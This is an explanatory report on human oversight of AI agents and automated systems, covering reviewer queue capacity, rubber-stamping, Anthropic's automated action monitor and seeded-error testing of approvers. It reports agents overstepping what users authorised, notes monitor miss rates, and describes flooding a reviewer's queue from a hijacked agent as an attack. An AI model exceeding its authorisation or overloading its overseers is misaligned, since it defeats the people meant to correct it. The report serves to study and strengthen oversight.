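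When trading began, senior employees saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts. Their monitoring screen raised no alarms and didn't show the account's limit, so they had to remember it. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy. The account mixed positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell where each position came from.

Knight had given its staff no procedure for such an incident or guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers also contained the old function, and further orders then activated it there.

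The people at Knight were present, and at least some were paying attention, but they failed to understand the problem or decide to disconnect the router. When they did send a command, it was the wrong one. A better-trained team might have disconnected the router within a minute or two, but at the average rate of loss, even that delay would have cost Knight $10 million or $20 million.

No human could have approved 1,500 trades a second, but a simple automatic limit could have stopped them. The account where the positions built up had a $2 million limit, and at the average pace Knight exceeded it in about a second, but the limit was not connected to anything that could halt the orders. Knight knew how to build automatic shutdowns, because one of its trading groups already had them for some of its strategies. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, its first under a rule that requires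 brokers to control the risks of their market access, including with limits that block orders automatically.

AI agents that handle invoices or write software are much slower than Knight's router, but people may check on them less often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports data from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on how long its coding agent works without human intervention. The median stretch was about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand stretches lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes the previous October. A user who checks the work only at the end of such a stretch is too late to stop anything the agent did near the beginning.

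### How many reviewers a gate needs

If the system holds each risky action until somebody approves it, the supervisor no longer has to rush to stop the action, but there must be enough reviewers to handle the requests. The number of reviewers needed is the number of requests per hour, times the minutes each review takes, divided by 60.

An opinion piece on the technology site HackerNoon, citing an unnamed analysis, gives the example of 50 agents that each make 20 tool calls an hour. A tool call is the use of another program, for instance to send an email or look up a record. If one call in ten needs approval, there are 100 requests an hour. At two minutes each, reviewing them takes 200 minutes, which would occupy 3.3 people for the full hour without a break.

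The two minutes per request matter as much as the number of agents. The article's fictional reviewer spends 11 seconds on each decision, a speed at which one person could clear all 100 requests in 18 minutes. If each request needed a ten-minute phone call, the same agents would need almost 17 reviewers. A company can hide a shortage of reviewers by shortening the reviews, so an auditor who hears that three people handle everything should ask how long they spend on each request.

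Large AI companies already run far more than fifty agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If each agent needed one two-minute approval an hour, Anthropic would need 1,000 people reviewing at every moment. It would need about 4,200 reviewers working 40-hour weeks to cover nights and weekends too.

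One approval an hour would still leave most of the work unreviewed. Anthropic counted more than a billion agent decisions that month, or roughly 45 per agent per hour. Reviewing all of them would take about 45,000 people working at once.

Anthropic instead uses software for the first check. According to Mint, an automated monitor checks every action, usually within seconds, before the agent carries it out. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system looks at activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a human.

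The blocked decisions come to about 29 an hour, far fewer than 45,000, so two people on duty could in principle review every one. But this arrangement depends on the monitor, because nobody reviews a harmful action in advance if the monitor lets it through, and the blocking rate doesn't measure how often that happens. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Anthropic measures the coverage, latency and escalation rate of its monitoring. All three are useful, but a monitor could score perfectly on coverage and latency and still miss most harmful actions. The figures are also Anthropic's own. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its employees, which might allow them to check the figures.

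### What happens when requests pile up

Requests arrive at irregular intervals, so a reviewer who has just enough capacity on average will often fall behind. The simplest standard queueing model, which can be used to estimate how far behind, assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of each other, at a steady average rate. It also assumes that reviews take two minutes on average but vary a lot, with many short ones and a few long ones, and that the reviewer takes requests in order, without breaks, and no request drops out.

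If she can handle *m* requests an hour and receives *r*, the average time from request to decision is 1/(*m* − *r*) hours. The share that takes longer than *t* hours is e^(−(*m* − *r*)*t*). If she can handle 30 an hour and receives 27, the average request takes 20 minutes, although the review itself averages only two. About 47% of requests take longer than 15 minutes, which is how long an approval request stays valid in Schrock's wire-transfer example.

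The table extends the calculation to reviewers who share a queue, assuming two gated requests per agent per hour, as in the fifty-agent example.

| Reviewers | Requests per hour | Agents per reviewer | Average time to a decision | Share over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 27 | 13–14 | 20 minutes | 47% |
| One | 15 | 7–8 | 4 minutes | 2% |
| Two, sharing a queue | 27 | 7 | 2.5 minutes | 0.1% |
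| Two, sharing a queue | 54 | 13–14 | 10.5 minutes | 24% |
| Four, sharing a queue | 100 | 12–13 | 4 minutes | 1% |

On these assumptions, one person working alone can supervise about seven agents, which takes up about half her day. Her idle time keeps waits short, and if a manager fills it with seven more agents, requests will wait more than five times as long. In a team of four, each person can supervise about twelve agents with similar delays, because somebody is usually free when a request comes in.

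These figures assume that a review takes two minutes on average. At ten minutes a review, even a person who never paused could keep up with only three such agents. Real queues also differ from the model. If every review took exactly two minutes, the 20-minute average would fall to 11. If all the agents started their payment runs at nine o'clock, the waits would be much longer, and the reviewer's breaks would lengthen them further.

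An attacker can also lengthen the queue. According to HackerNoon, a guide from the security organisation OWASP lists overwhelming the human reviewer as a form of attack. If a hijacked agent added ten requests an hour to a reviewer's usual 15, the average delay would rise from 4 minutes to 12. A cap on the number of requests each agent may submit would limit the added delay, and a sudden jump in requests should trigger an alarm.

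### Five ways to reduce the load

Requiring approval for fewer actions is usually the most effective remedy. If one call in twenty needed approval instead of one in ten, the fifty agents would keep 1.7 people busy instead of 3.3. HackerNoon recommends that people define in advance what an agent may do alone, such as reading contracts, and keep live approval for actions like changing where payments go. Any harmful action not on the approval list then goes ahead unseen. The article also suggests using the agent's own confidence to decide what to escalate. This is riskier, because an agent that has paid this supplier every month for years might treat the fraudulent €48,000 invoice as routine.

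Delaying an action gives the supervisor more time but does not reduce the work. The company could hold every payment to a new account for 24 hours so that the manager can object. If the company also notifies the supplier at its old address, the real supplier can object too. But if the payment goes out automatically after the delay, the manager can veto it but does not have to approve it. A delay is also useless for actions that are valuable only if they happen quickly.

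With batching, the manager reviews similar requests together. If she can check 20 supplier payments in 15 minutes because she has the right files open, her capacity rises from 30 an hour to 80. A changed account number may also stand out more beside 19 unchanged ones. But the first payment has to wait until the batch is full, and its approval request may expire before then. Approving the whole batch with a single click also makes it easy to approve some payments without checking them.

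Automatic refusal on timeout keeps an overloaded gate safe but delays payments to suppliers. It can also add to the overload. If 47% of 27 requests an hour expire and the agents resubmit them, the reviewer faces about 40 requests an hour but can handle only 30. The software should therefore remove expired requests from her queue before she spends time on them, and limit how often an agent may retry.

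In a small team handling 27 requests an hour, hiring a second reviewer cuts the average delay from 20 minutes to two and a half. In a large operation, wages are the main expense. At an assumed €40 an hour, a two-minute review costs €1.33, which is negligible for a €48,000 payment but too much for a box of staples. Keeping a thousand reviewers on duty around the clock would cost about €350 million a year. HackerNoon also objects that extra reviewers diffuse responsibility, a risk that Gaube and colleagues found in their hiring case. The risk is real when several people each see only part of a case, but much smaller when one named person is responsible for each request and sees all of it.

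### Whether people can keep up at all

Critics of approval gates conclude from this arithmetic that human review cannot last as agents spread. People buy agents for their speed, and a gate removes much of that speed. Programmers know this effect as Amdahl's law, under which the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get. If human review made up a tenth of a project's time, even infinitely fast agents could make the project at most ten times faster. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. A company that reviews everything may lose business to competitors that review less.

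A deployer doesn't have to run 50 agents. It chooses how many to start, how fast they work and what they may access, and it could let the number of reviewers limit the number of agents. A company with two reviewers could run 15 agents and add more when it hires more people. If it runs 50 anyway, it can't blame the speed of AI when nobody reads the requests. The choice is still the company's even though running fewer agents puts it at a disadvantage against competitors, and that disadvantage is an argument for rules that bind them all.

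The critics are right about requiring approval for every action, as the figure of 45,000 reviewers shows. Their argument is much weaker against requiring it only for the few actions that are both serious and hard to undo. However, software that blocks a cyberattack or brakes for a pedestrian would do more harm by waiting for approval. A person can instead set its limits beforehand and decide what happens after it has entered its safe state.

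Knight could have combined the two by having the $2 million limit halt the router and letting only a named employee restart it. Some customers' orders would have gone out late that morning, but the technicians could have looked for the fault while trading was stopped.

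## Why approvals become rubber stamps and what reduces it

Even with a short queue and ten minutes to spare, the finance manager may rubber-stamp the €48,000 payment, approving it without the scrutiny an approval is supposed to represent. She may trust the agent's summary more than her own doubts (automation bias). She may have approved so many harmless payments that she clicks before she reads (habituation). Or she may notice the new account number and approve anyway, because her boss counts how many payments she clears.

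The remedy depends on why a manager rubber-stamps the agent's requests. Her boss may punish her for refusing, which a redesigned screen won't fix, or she may believe everything the agent writes, in which case a better boss won't help.

| Cause | How it would show in the data | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | She judges cases correctly alone, but wrongly after seeing wrong advice | The wrong advice came mostly on hard cases |
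| Habituation | She decides faster and catches fewer errors as prompts pile up, and recovers after a break | The later cases were harder, or she was tired for other reasons |
| Institutional pressure | Her refusals rise or fall when her targets change | The mix of cases changed at the same time |

Most approval logs record only the decision and the time, which isn't enough to tell these causes apart. To detect automation bias, a company also needs to know how the approver judges similar cases without the agent's advice. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest looking for review times that fall while the approval rate stays constant, or that don't rise as the agent's work gets more complex. Either pattern would be a good reason to investigate, though pressure from a boss to hurry would produce much the same pattern as boredom.

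### Believing the machine

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested what happens when a trusted AI aid goes wrong. They asked 48 people to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, and told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. The researchers describe all 48 as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students.

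Each participant judged 40 recordings in four blocks of ten. The AI was right 90% of the time in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third, and never in the fourth. In the fourth block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra clue.

Participants' accuracy fell from about 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of them had to record their own judgment before seeing the AI's, and the accuracy of those first judgments did not decline significantly. So the participants could still do the task, but in the last three blocks they did worse with the AI than without it. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

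In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, the participants' 58% accuracy means that they rejected 58% of its answers. Tossing a coin between the two options would have rejected 50%. In the first block, accepting every answer would have scored 90%. The participants scored 81%, so they lost more accuracy by overruling good advice than they gained by correcting bad advice.

Participants also became less confident in their first judgments, although those judgments were no less accurate than before. Their confidence fell before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI. If they are right, telling the person who approves an AI agent's payments that the agent is highly accurate makes her job harder.

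Doctors could do better or worse in practice than they did in this experiment. Real malfunctions are usually subtler than an AI that is always wrong, and doctors at work are busier, but they can also examine the patient, which these participants could not. Reliability always declined in the same order, so the order itself may have affected the results. It is also unclear how much of the drop in the last block came from the mismatched pictures.

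Experience gives some protection against wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Correct suggestions also helped readers, so these gaps overstate how much wrong suggestions lowered accuracy compared with reading alone. Still, a company that gives the approval job to its newest accountant has probably chosen the person most easily misled by a wrong summary.

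Experts can also err by ignoring good advice, so a reviewer who resists an AI's recommendations isn't necessarily a good one. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* compared how cardiologists reported on a narrowed heart valve with and without AI assistance. The AI identified every independently confirmed severe case, while cardiologists working alone had misdiagnosed about a fifth of them. Their reporting patterns stayed similar when they had the AI's help, particularly among the most experienced. The researchers had selected the cases, so the error rate is a poor guide to ordinary practice.

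### Clicking through prompts

Habituation develops through repetition, unlike automation bias, which can affect the first case a person sees. Users of coding agents can face many repeated requests for approval. Until August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code by default asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Its later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%.

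A high approval rate proves little by itself, since most commands are harmless. A perfect reviewer who saw 100 prompts, three of them bad, would also approve 97. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they do think about some requests. But a user may reject a plan just because she prefers another approach, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of scrutiny.

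Users turning off the prompts is better evidence of fatigue. According to the same post, 62% of users had at some point either bypassed permissions or turned off Claude Code's prompts for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Prompting too often may therefore lead users to remove the approval step altogether.

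Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who used the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers who saw it early in a session refused about 17% of the time, while those who had already seen 50 or more prompts refused about 5% of the time.

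Some of that is probably habituation, but each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. The testers also weren't protecting their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer whose database is at stake. The 17% figure may matter more, because it means that about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts, and fatigue can't explain most of those approvals.

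Anthropic published these results to support replacing the prompts with its own software. To test that software, the company collected 52 cases in which the agent had overstepped what its user wanted. It included some of them because an employee had refused the action at the time, which shows that its engineers do catch some dangerous commands in real work. Nobody knows how many similar actions employees approved without noticing the problem.

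### When the organisation wants a yes

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna spent too little time on each decision for their alertness to matter. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 on a Cigna system called PXDX, which checked whether Cigna accepted the test or procedure in each claim for the patient's diagnosis. If it did not, the system prepared a denial for a company doctor to sign. Former employees said that doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

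Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending ten minutes on each file would have taken 50,000 hours, enough to occupy about 145 doctors full-time for the two months.

Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many of these cases they had cleared. It also had a financial reason to continue the denials. When it considered adding one nerve test to the list, it estimated that the change would lead to 17,800 more rejected claims a year and save about $2.4 million. It expected only 5% of people to appeal a PXDX denial, so few mistaken denials would be returned to the doctors who had signed them.

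Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and disputed that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment and so denied nobody care. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team designed the system, also defended it, but said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these cases and that the list let Cigna cheaply refuse claims it was entitled to refuse. If he is right, an openly automatic refusal would have been more honest than one with a doctor's signature, though insurance rules in many states require a doctor's review.

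In March 2025 a federal judge let part of a class action against Cigna go ahead but dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for denied benefits, with permission to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). The two sides were still taking witness testimony in August 2026, as their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows, so the court has not yet decided whether the reviews were adequate.

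The evidence is more contested for Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. Longreads (2024) quotes an investigation by Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine, which reported that the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists early in the war. Officers reportedly did not have to check thoroughly why the system had chosen someone or examine the raw intelligence. One source said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male.

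The same investigation reported that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Checking the target's sex could not reveal that the system had wrongly marked a man as a militant. If the source's account is accurate, the review could not catch most of the system's possible errors, however carefully the officer carried it out.

The Israeli military rejects this picture, saying that the system's output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions. In a response that The Conversation quotes, it says that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the definitions in international law. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts at least partly compatible and raises the question of what analysis followed the system's initial output. Both accounts could be true, since the military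 is describing its rules and the source is describing what one person did. The 20-second figure doesn't show how long other officers took. Records of the time spent on each target, the intelligence that analysts opened and the targets they rejected would do much to settle the matter, but outsiders don't have them.

### Whether human review can make things worse

The patient in ProPublica's report received a letter, signed by a doctor, saying his blood test was not medically necessary. He was a physician himself and suspected nobody had looked at his case. Many people would have assumed from the signature that the doctor had reviewed it.

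The policy scholar Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed systems. An agency can justify using an algorithm that is too unreliable to defend on its own by pointing to the person who checks it. If that person can't catch the errors, the requirement falsely reassures the public. It also shifts blame from those who chose the system to the employee who clicked "approve". On this view, an organisation should have to justify using the system at all, and show that people can oversee it, before anyone accepts human review as a safeguard.

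This is a strong objection to using a reviewer as a substitute for testing the system. It is weaker against requiring approval for a system that already works well, where the reviewer only has to catch occasional exceptions. Removing human approval would not improve a bad system either. Without the doctors' signatures, Cigna would still have rejected the claims on its list, and patients would have lost a named person whose decision they could challenge. It is more sensible to require evidence that the review works than to abolish it.

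Mitchell and colleagues, of the AI company Hugging Face and the research institute Data & Society, argue that supervising AI agents makes people worse at supervising them. A supervisor's skills fade for lack of practice, as Bainbridge warned, and approving one prompt after another makes her passive. Developers may then treat her approvals as a sign of success when they train the next model, which trains the model to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that a tired person will accept.

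Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives the user something to evaluate, whereas an agent asks her to authorise a step in a long plan while the plan is running. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but note that people seldom read them in detail and that an explanation can be wrong. The third is that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary, which they consider unproven. Trying to align models by training them on the approvals of worn-out reviewers may reinforce the problem.

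The position paper has no experiment of its own and relies heavily on research into other kinds of automation and on developers' self-reports. The evidence for approval fatigue is fairly good. The claim about lost skill is plausible but less well supported for people who supervise agents. In the heart-sound experiment, participants' unaided accuracy held steady while their confidence fell, but a session of 40 recordings is far too short to show what years of supervision would do. The training loop is a hypothesis, described in the paper as "potential".

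### The case for asking people less often

Based on its data, Anthropic stopped asking most users to approve each command. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans run in "auto mode", in which software decides which actions may proceed. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on several of these plans.

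Harmless operations, such as reading files, run without a check. For riskier ones, a fast filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower model then reasons about the flagged actions and blocks any that seem dangerous or that the user did not authorise. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software hands the decision back to a person.

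Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers, while the testers themselves blocked 13.6%. In an earlier test, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. It did somewhat worse on the 52 real cases of overstepping, missing 17%, though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the software had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. A user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. An overly broad mandate for payments creates the same problem.

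Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

The results give good reason to replace approvals that people give without thinking. They don't show that software does better than a careful reviewer, because the testers were mostly not careful. In its earlier post, Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who scrutinises every action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

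Selective review lets people focus on those high-stakes cases. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of the tool calls in a sample of nearly a million appeared irreversible. The fifty agents from the earlier workload example make 1,000 tool calls an hour. At two minutes each, reviewing all of them would occupy 33 people, but reviewing 0.8% would take one person 16 minutes of each hour. The 0.8% comes from Claude's own classification, and about half of the calls were for software engineering, where many mistakes are easy to undo. An agent that makes payments would have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

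Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action. It found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic reads this as a shift from approving to monitoring. The Decoder is more skeptical, noting that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These reasons suggest that an interruption shows a user was present, but seldom that they prevented harm.

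People who have to check everything tend to dislike it. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for errors the AI was prone to, or to concentrate on borderline cases. They also liked focusing on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which is a poor way to find mistakes. These are impressions from small workshops, not measurements of accuracy, but they suggest that a company should decide which cases need review rather than let reviewers pick the ones they prefer.

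Whichever actions the company selects for human review, reviewers will not see errors in the rest. Someone should therefore check a random sample of the unreviewed actions from time to time.

### What reduces rubber-stamping

A popular remedy for automation bias is to make people judge a case before they see the AI's answer. Schlicker and colleagues expected this to help, but in the last block of their study, participants who judged first were 52% accurate, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, the 13-point gap has a margin of error of about 14 points, so judging first may not have done any harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

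The participants' first judgments were better than their final ones in the last three blocks. Judging first failed because they could change their minds, and they changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. A company could instead lock the first judgment and send any disagreement with the agent to another person. The experiment did not test that version, and it would take extra time even when the agent was right.

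Explanations from the AI seem to help reviewers little. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a trial in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. When the AI also explained its predictions, accuracy was 63.9%, an improvement that could have been due to chance. An explanation from the system that made the mistake is not independent evidence, and it may make the mistake more persuasive.

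Removing such explanations may help more. Anthropic's approval software receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's account of why an action is safe. When Anthropic also gave it that account and the results of earlier commands, it performed worse on the test set of real cases where agents overstepped. The test set was small, and people may respond differently from software, but the result supports showing the finance manager the old invoice and the new account number before any argument from the agent, or perhaps instead of it.

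The evidence on training is thin. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. AI-Rx, a newsletter that appears to describe the same trial, says that 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six cases. Half received error-free suggestions from ChatGPT, and half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three cases. According to the newsletter, the physicians still deferred to wrong advice. Because all of them had been trained, the trial can't show whether training reduces the problem, only that it doesn't eliminate it.

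Friction means making approval take some effort, for example by asking the approver what evidence would change their mind. Asking approvers to judge first is a form of friction, and it is discouraging that it failed. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, and Claude Code's users have shown that people can rubber-stamp prompts they dislike. Friction is therefore best kept for the few actions that warrant it. It should also require an answer that differs from case to case, such as the account number on last year's invoice, because people soon learn to give a fixed answer without thinking.

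A second reviewer helps only if that person catches what the first one missed. Anthropic's experiment allows a rough test of this. Auto mode let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused six of those, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the commands. The testers therefore tended to miss the same commands as the software, and adding them as a second check would have raised the catch rate only from 89% to 89.6%. More careful reviewers would presumably raise it more.

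The Cigna patient's appeal also shows why independence matters. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying the patient had no previously documented vitamin D deficiency, even though the blood test was meant to check for one. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. One case can't show how often outside reviewers overturn denials that company doctors have upheld.

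Mitchell and colleagues propose breaks, rotation between tasks and limits on workload, but don't measure their effects. Anthropic's experiment gives a rough upper limit on what rest might achieve. If a break fully restored a tired tester, the refusal rate would rise from about 5% to about 17%. That would be a large relative gain, but the tester would still approve most dangerous commands. Limiting the number of prompts is worthwhile, but it can't fix an approval step that fresh reviewers also fail to take seriously.

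None of this helps when a reviewer recognises a bad decision but has a reason to approve it anyway. Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers should not benefit from approval, and that employers should drop output targets that discourage scrutiny. The effects of these proposals haven't been measured either, but they address the kind of pressure that Cigna's scorecards illustrate. The finance manager's boss could stop counting the payments she clears and tell her that a supplier's complaint about a late payment won't count against her. He could also ask someone outside the accounts department to handle suppliers' complaints, so that she doesn't get angry phone calls when a careful check delays a payment.

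## Testing whether the supervisor catches mistakes

Even if the finance manager's company dropped her targets and shortened her queue, it might still not know whether she would catch the next changed account number. Her approval log won't show how many mistakes she catches, so the company has to plant some to find out.

### What override rates and review times can show

The override rate is the share of proposals that a supervisor rejects or changes. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 proposals and 1% of them are wrong. A careful reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones and rejects 2% of the good ones, which gives her an override rate of 2.58%. Another reviewer who reads nothing and rejects 2.58% of the proposals at random has the same override rate.

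| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals rejected, out of 100 | 60 | 2 or 3 |
| Good proposals rejected, out of 9,900 | 198 | about 255 |
| Total rejected | 258 | 258 |
| Share of rejections that were right | 23% | 1% |

The override rate can't distinguish between them, and a company that demanded a minimum rate could get it from either. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), cites an outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the algorithm's recommendations in 95% of cases. That could mean the officers trusted a good tool or that they had stopped thinking. It depends on how often VioGén was wrong and whether officers overruled it in those cases.

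A company can learn more from an override rate of zero if it knows roughly how often the agent errs. If 1% of proposals are wrong and a reviewer has approved 1,000 in a row, she has almost certainly approved some bad ones.

A second person who rechecked the rejections would expose the random reviewer, because only 1% of his rejections were right. But rechecking rejections doesn't reveal the errors a reviewer missed. Someone who caught only six of the 100 errors and rejected 20 good proposals would also be right in 23% of her rejections. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested software that looks for mistakes in AI research papers. Human researchers confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it reported, or 83%, but the software found only 60% of the 90 mistakes that the researchers inserted.

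Review time can rule out scrutiny but can't confirm it. A manager who approves a 600-word contract after eight seconds hasn't read it, unless she had already seen it elsewhere. If the request stays open for ten minutes, she may have read every word or left her desk. Averages can hide both problems. If 90 approvals take five seconds each and ten requests stay open for 20 minutes each, the average is about two minutes, which seems reasonable.

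### How to plant a mistake

In Anthropic's experiment, each tester saw one planted dangerous command. A company can place such seeded errors among its own supervisors' real cases during normal work:

1. **Choose the types of error.** Past fraud, near misses and complaints are good sources. For supplier payments, the list might include a changed account number, a duplicate invoice, a wrong amount and a missing purchase order.
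2. **Build the cases.** Someone outside the accounts department copies a genuine request, changes one detail, and records the right answer where the reviewer can't see it.
3. **Insert them unannounced.** Staff should know that tests take place, but not when. The software picks the moments at random and shows the request on the usual screen.
4. **Block the effects.** The payment system holds a separate list of the seeded cases and refuses to pay them, even if the manager approves.
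5. **Record every decision.** The company needs her decisions on the seeded cases and her rejections of real ones.
6. **Give feedback.** Once she has decided, the software tells her that the case was a test and what was wrong with it.

Blocking the test's effects takes some care. If the company uses signed approvals, a manager who misses the seeded error has produced a valid signature for a fraudulent payment, so the payment system must cancel it at once. A manager who notices the error may rightly decide to phone the supplier, who has never heard of the invoice. The software should let her mark the case as "under investigation", which counts as a catch and reveals the test before she makes the call.

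A signature can show that the manager's key approved a payment, and a gaze record can show that she looked at the account number. Planting an error in the account number can show whether she noticed it and was willing to reject the payment. This tests her attention, time, judgment and freedom to refuse together. If her boss's complaints about delays make her approve payments she doubts, her catch rate will fall. A miss doesn't show why she approved the payment, so someone has to ask her.

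### Hits, false alarms and bias

A reviewer could catch every seeded error by rejecting everything, so the company needs to measure both her hit rate (the share of wrong proposals she rejects) and her false-alarm rate (the share of good proposals she rejects). The seeded errors provide the hit rate. To get the false-alarm rate, someone has to recheck the real proposals she rejected, which is manageable because there are few of them.

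Psychologists developed signal detection theory to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. The theory supplies two measures:

- **Sensitivity:** *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)
- **Bias:** *c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

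The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A *d′* of zero means the reviewer can't tell good proposals from bad. A high *c* means she is reluctant to reject anything.

The careful reviewer, with 60% hits and 2% false alarms, has a *d′* of about 2.3 and a *c* of 0.9. The random reviewer's *d′* is zero. Suppose the careful reviewer's boss tells her to reject anything that looks slightly odd, and her false-alarm rate rises to 10%. If her sensitivity stays the same, she will catch about 85% of the errors. Across 10,000 proposals, she will catch 25 more errors and hold up almost 800 more good payments. This may be worth it for large payments to new accounts, but probably not for payments for stationery.

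The right remedy depends on which measure is the problem. If *d′* is low, the reviewer needs better information, more training or more time. If *c* is high, she may only need permission to reject actions more often. The formulas assume that the evidence in good and bad cases follows bell curves of equal width, and they don't work when either rate is exactly 0% or 100%. Reporting the two rates side by side is enough for most companies.

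### How many seeded errors are enough

Suppose the manager catches all 59 seeded errors. If her true catch rate were only 95%, the chance of this would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The result therefore supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that she catches more than 95% of such errors. In general, to support a claim that her catch rate exceeds *p* at the same confidence, the company needs ln(0.05)/ln(*p*) seeded errors, rounded up, and she must catch them all.

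At 200 reviews a day with 1% of them seeded, she sees two seeded errors a day.

| Catch rate to exceed | Seeds needed with no miss | Working days | Seeds needed with one miss | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 7 | 22 | 11 |
| 90% | 29 | 15 | 46 | 23 |
| 95% | 59 | 30 | 93 | 47 |
| 99% | 299 | 150 | 473 | 237 |

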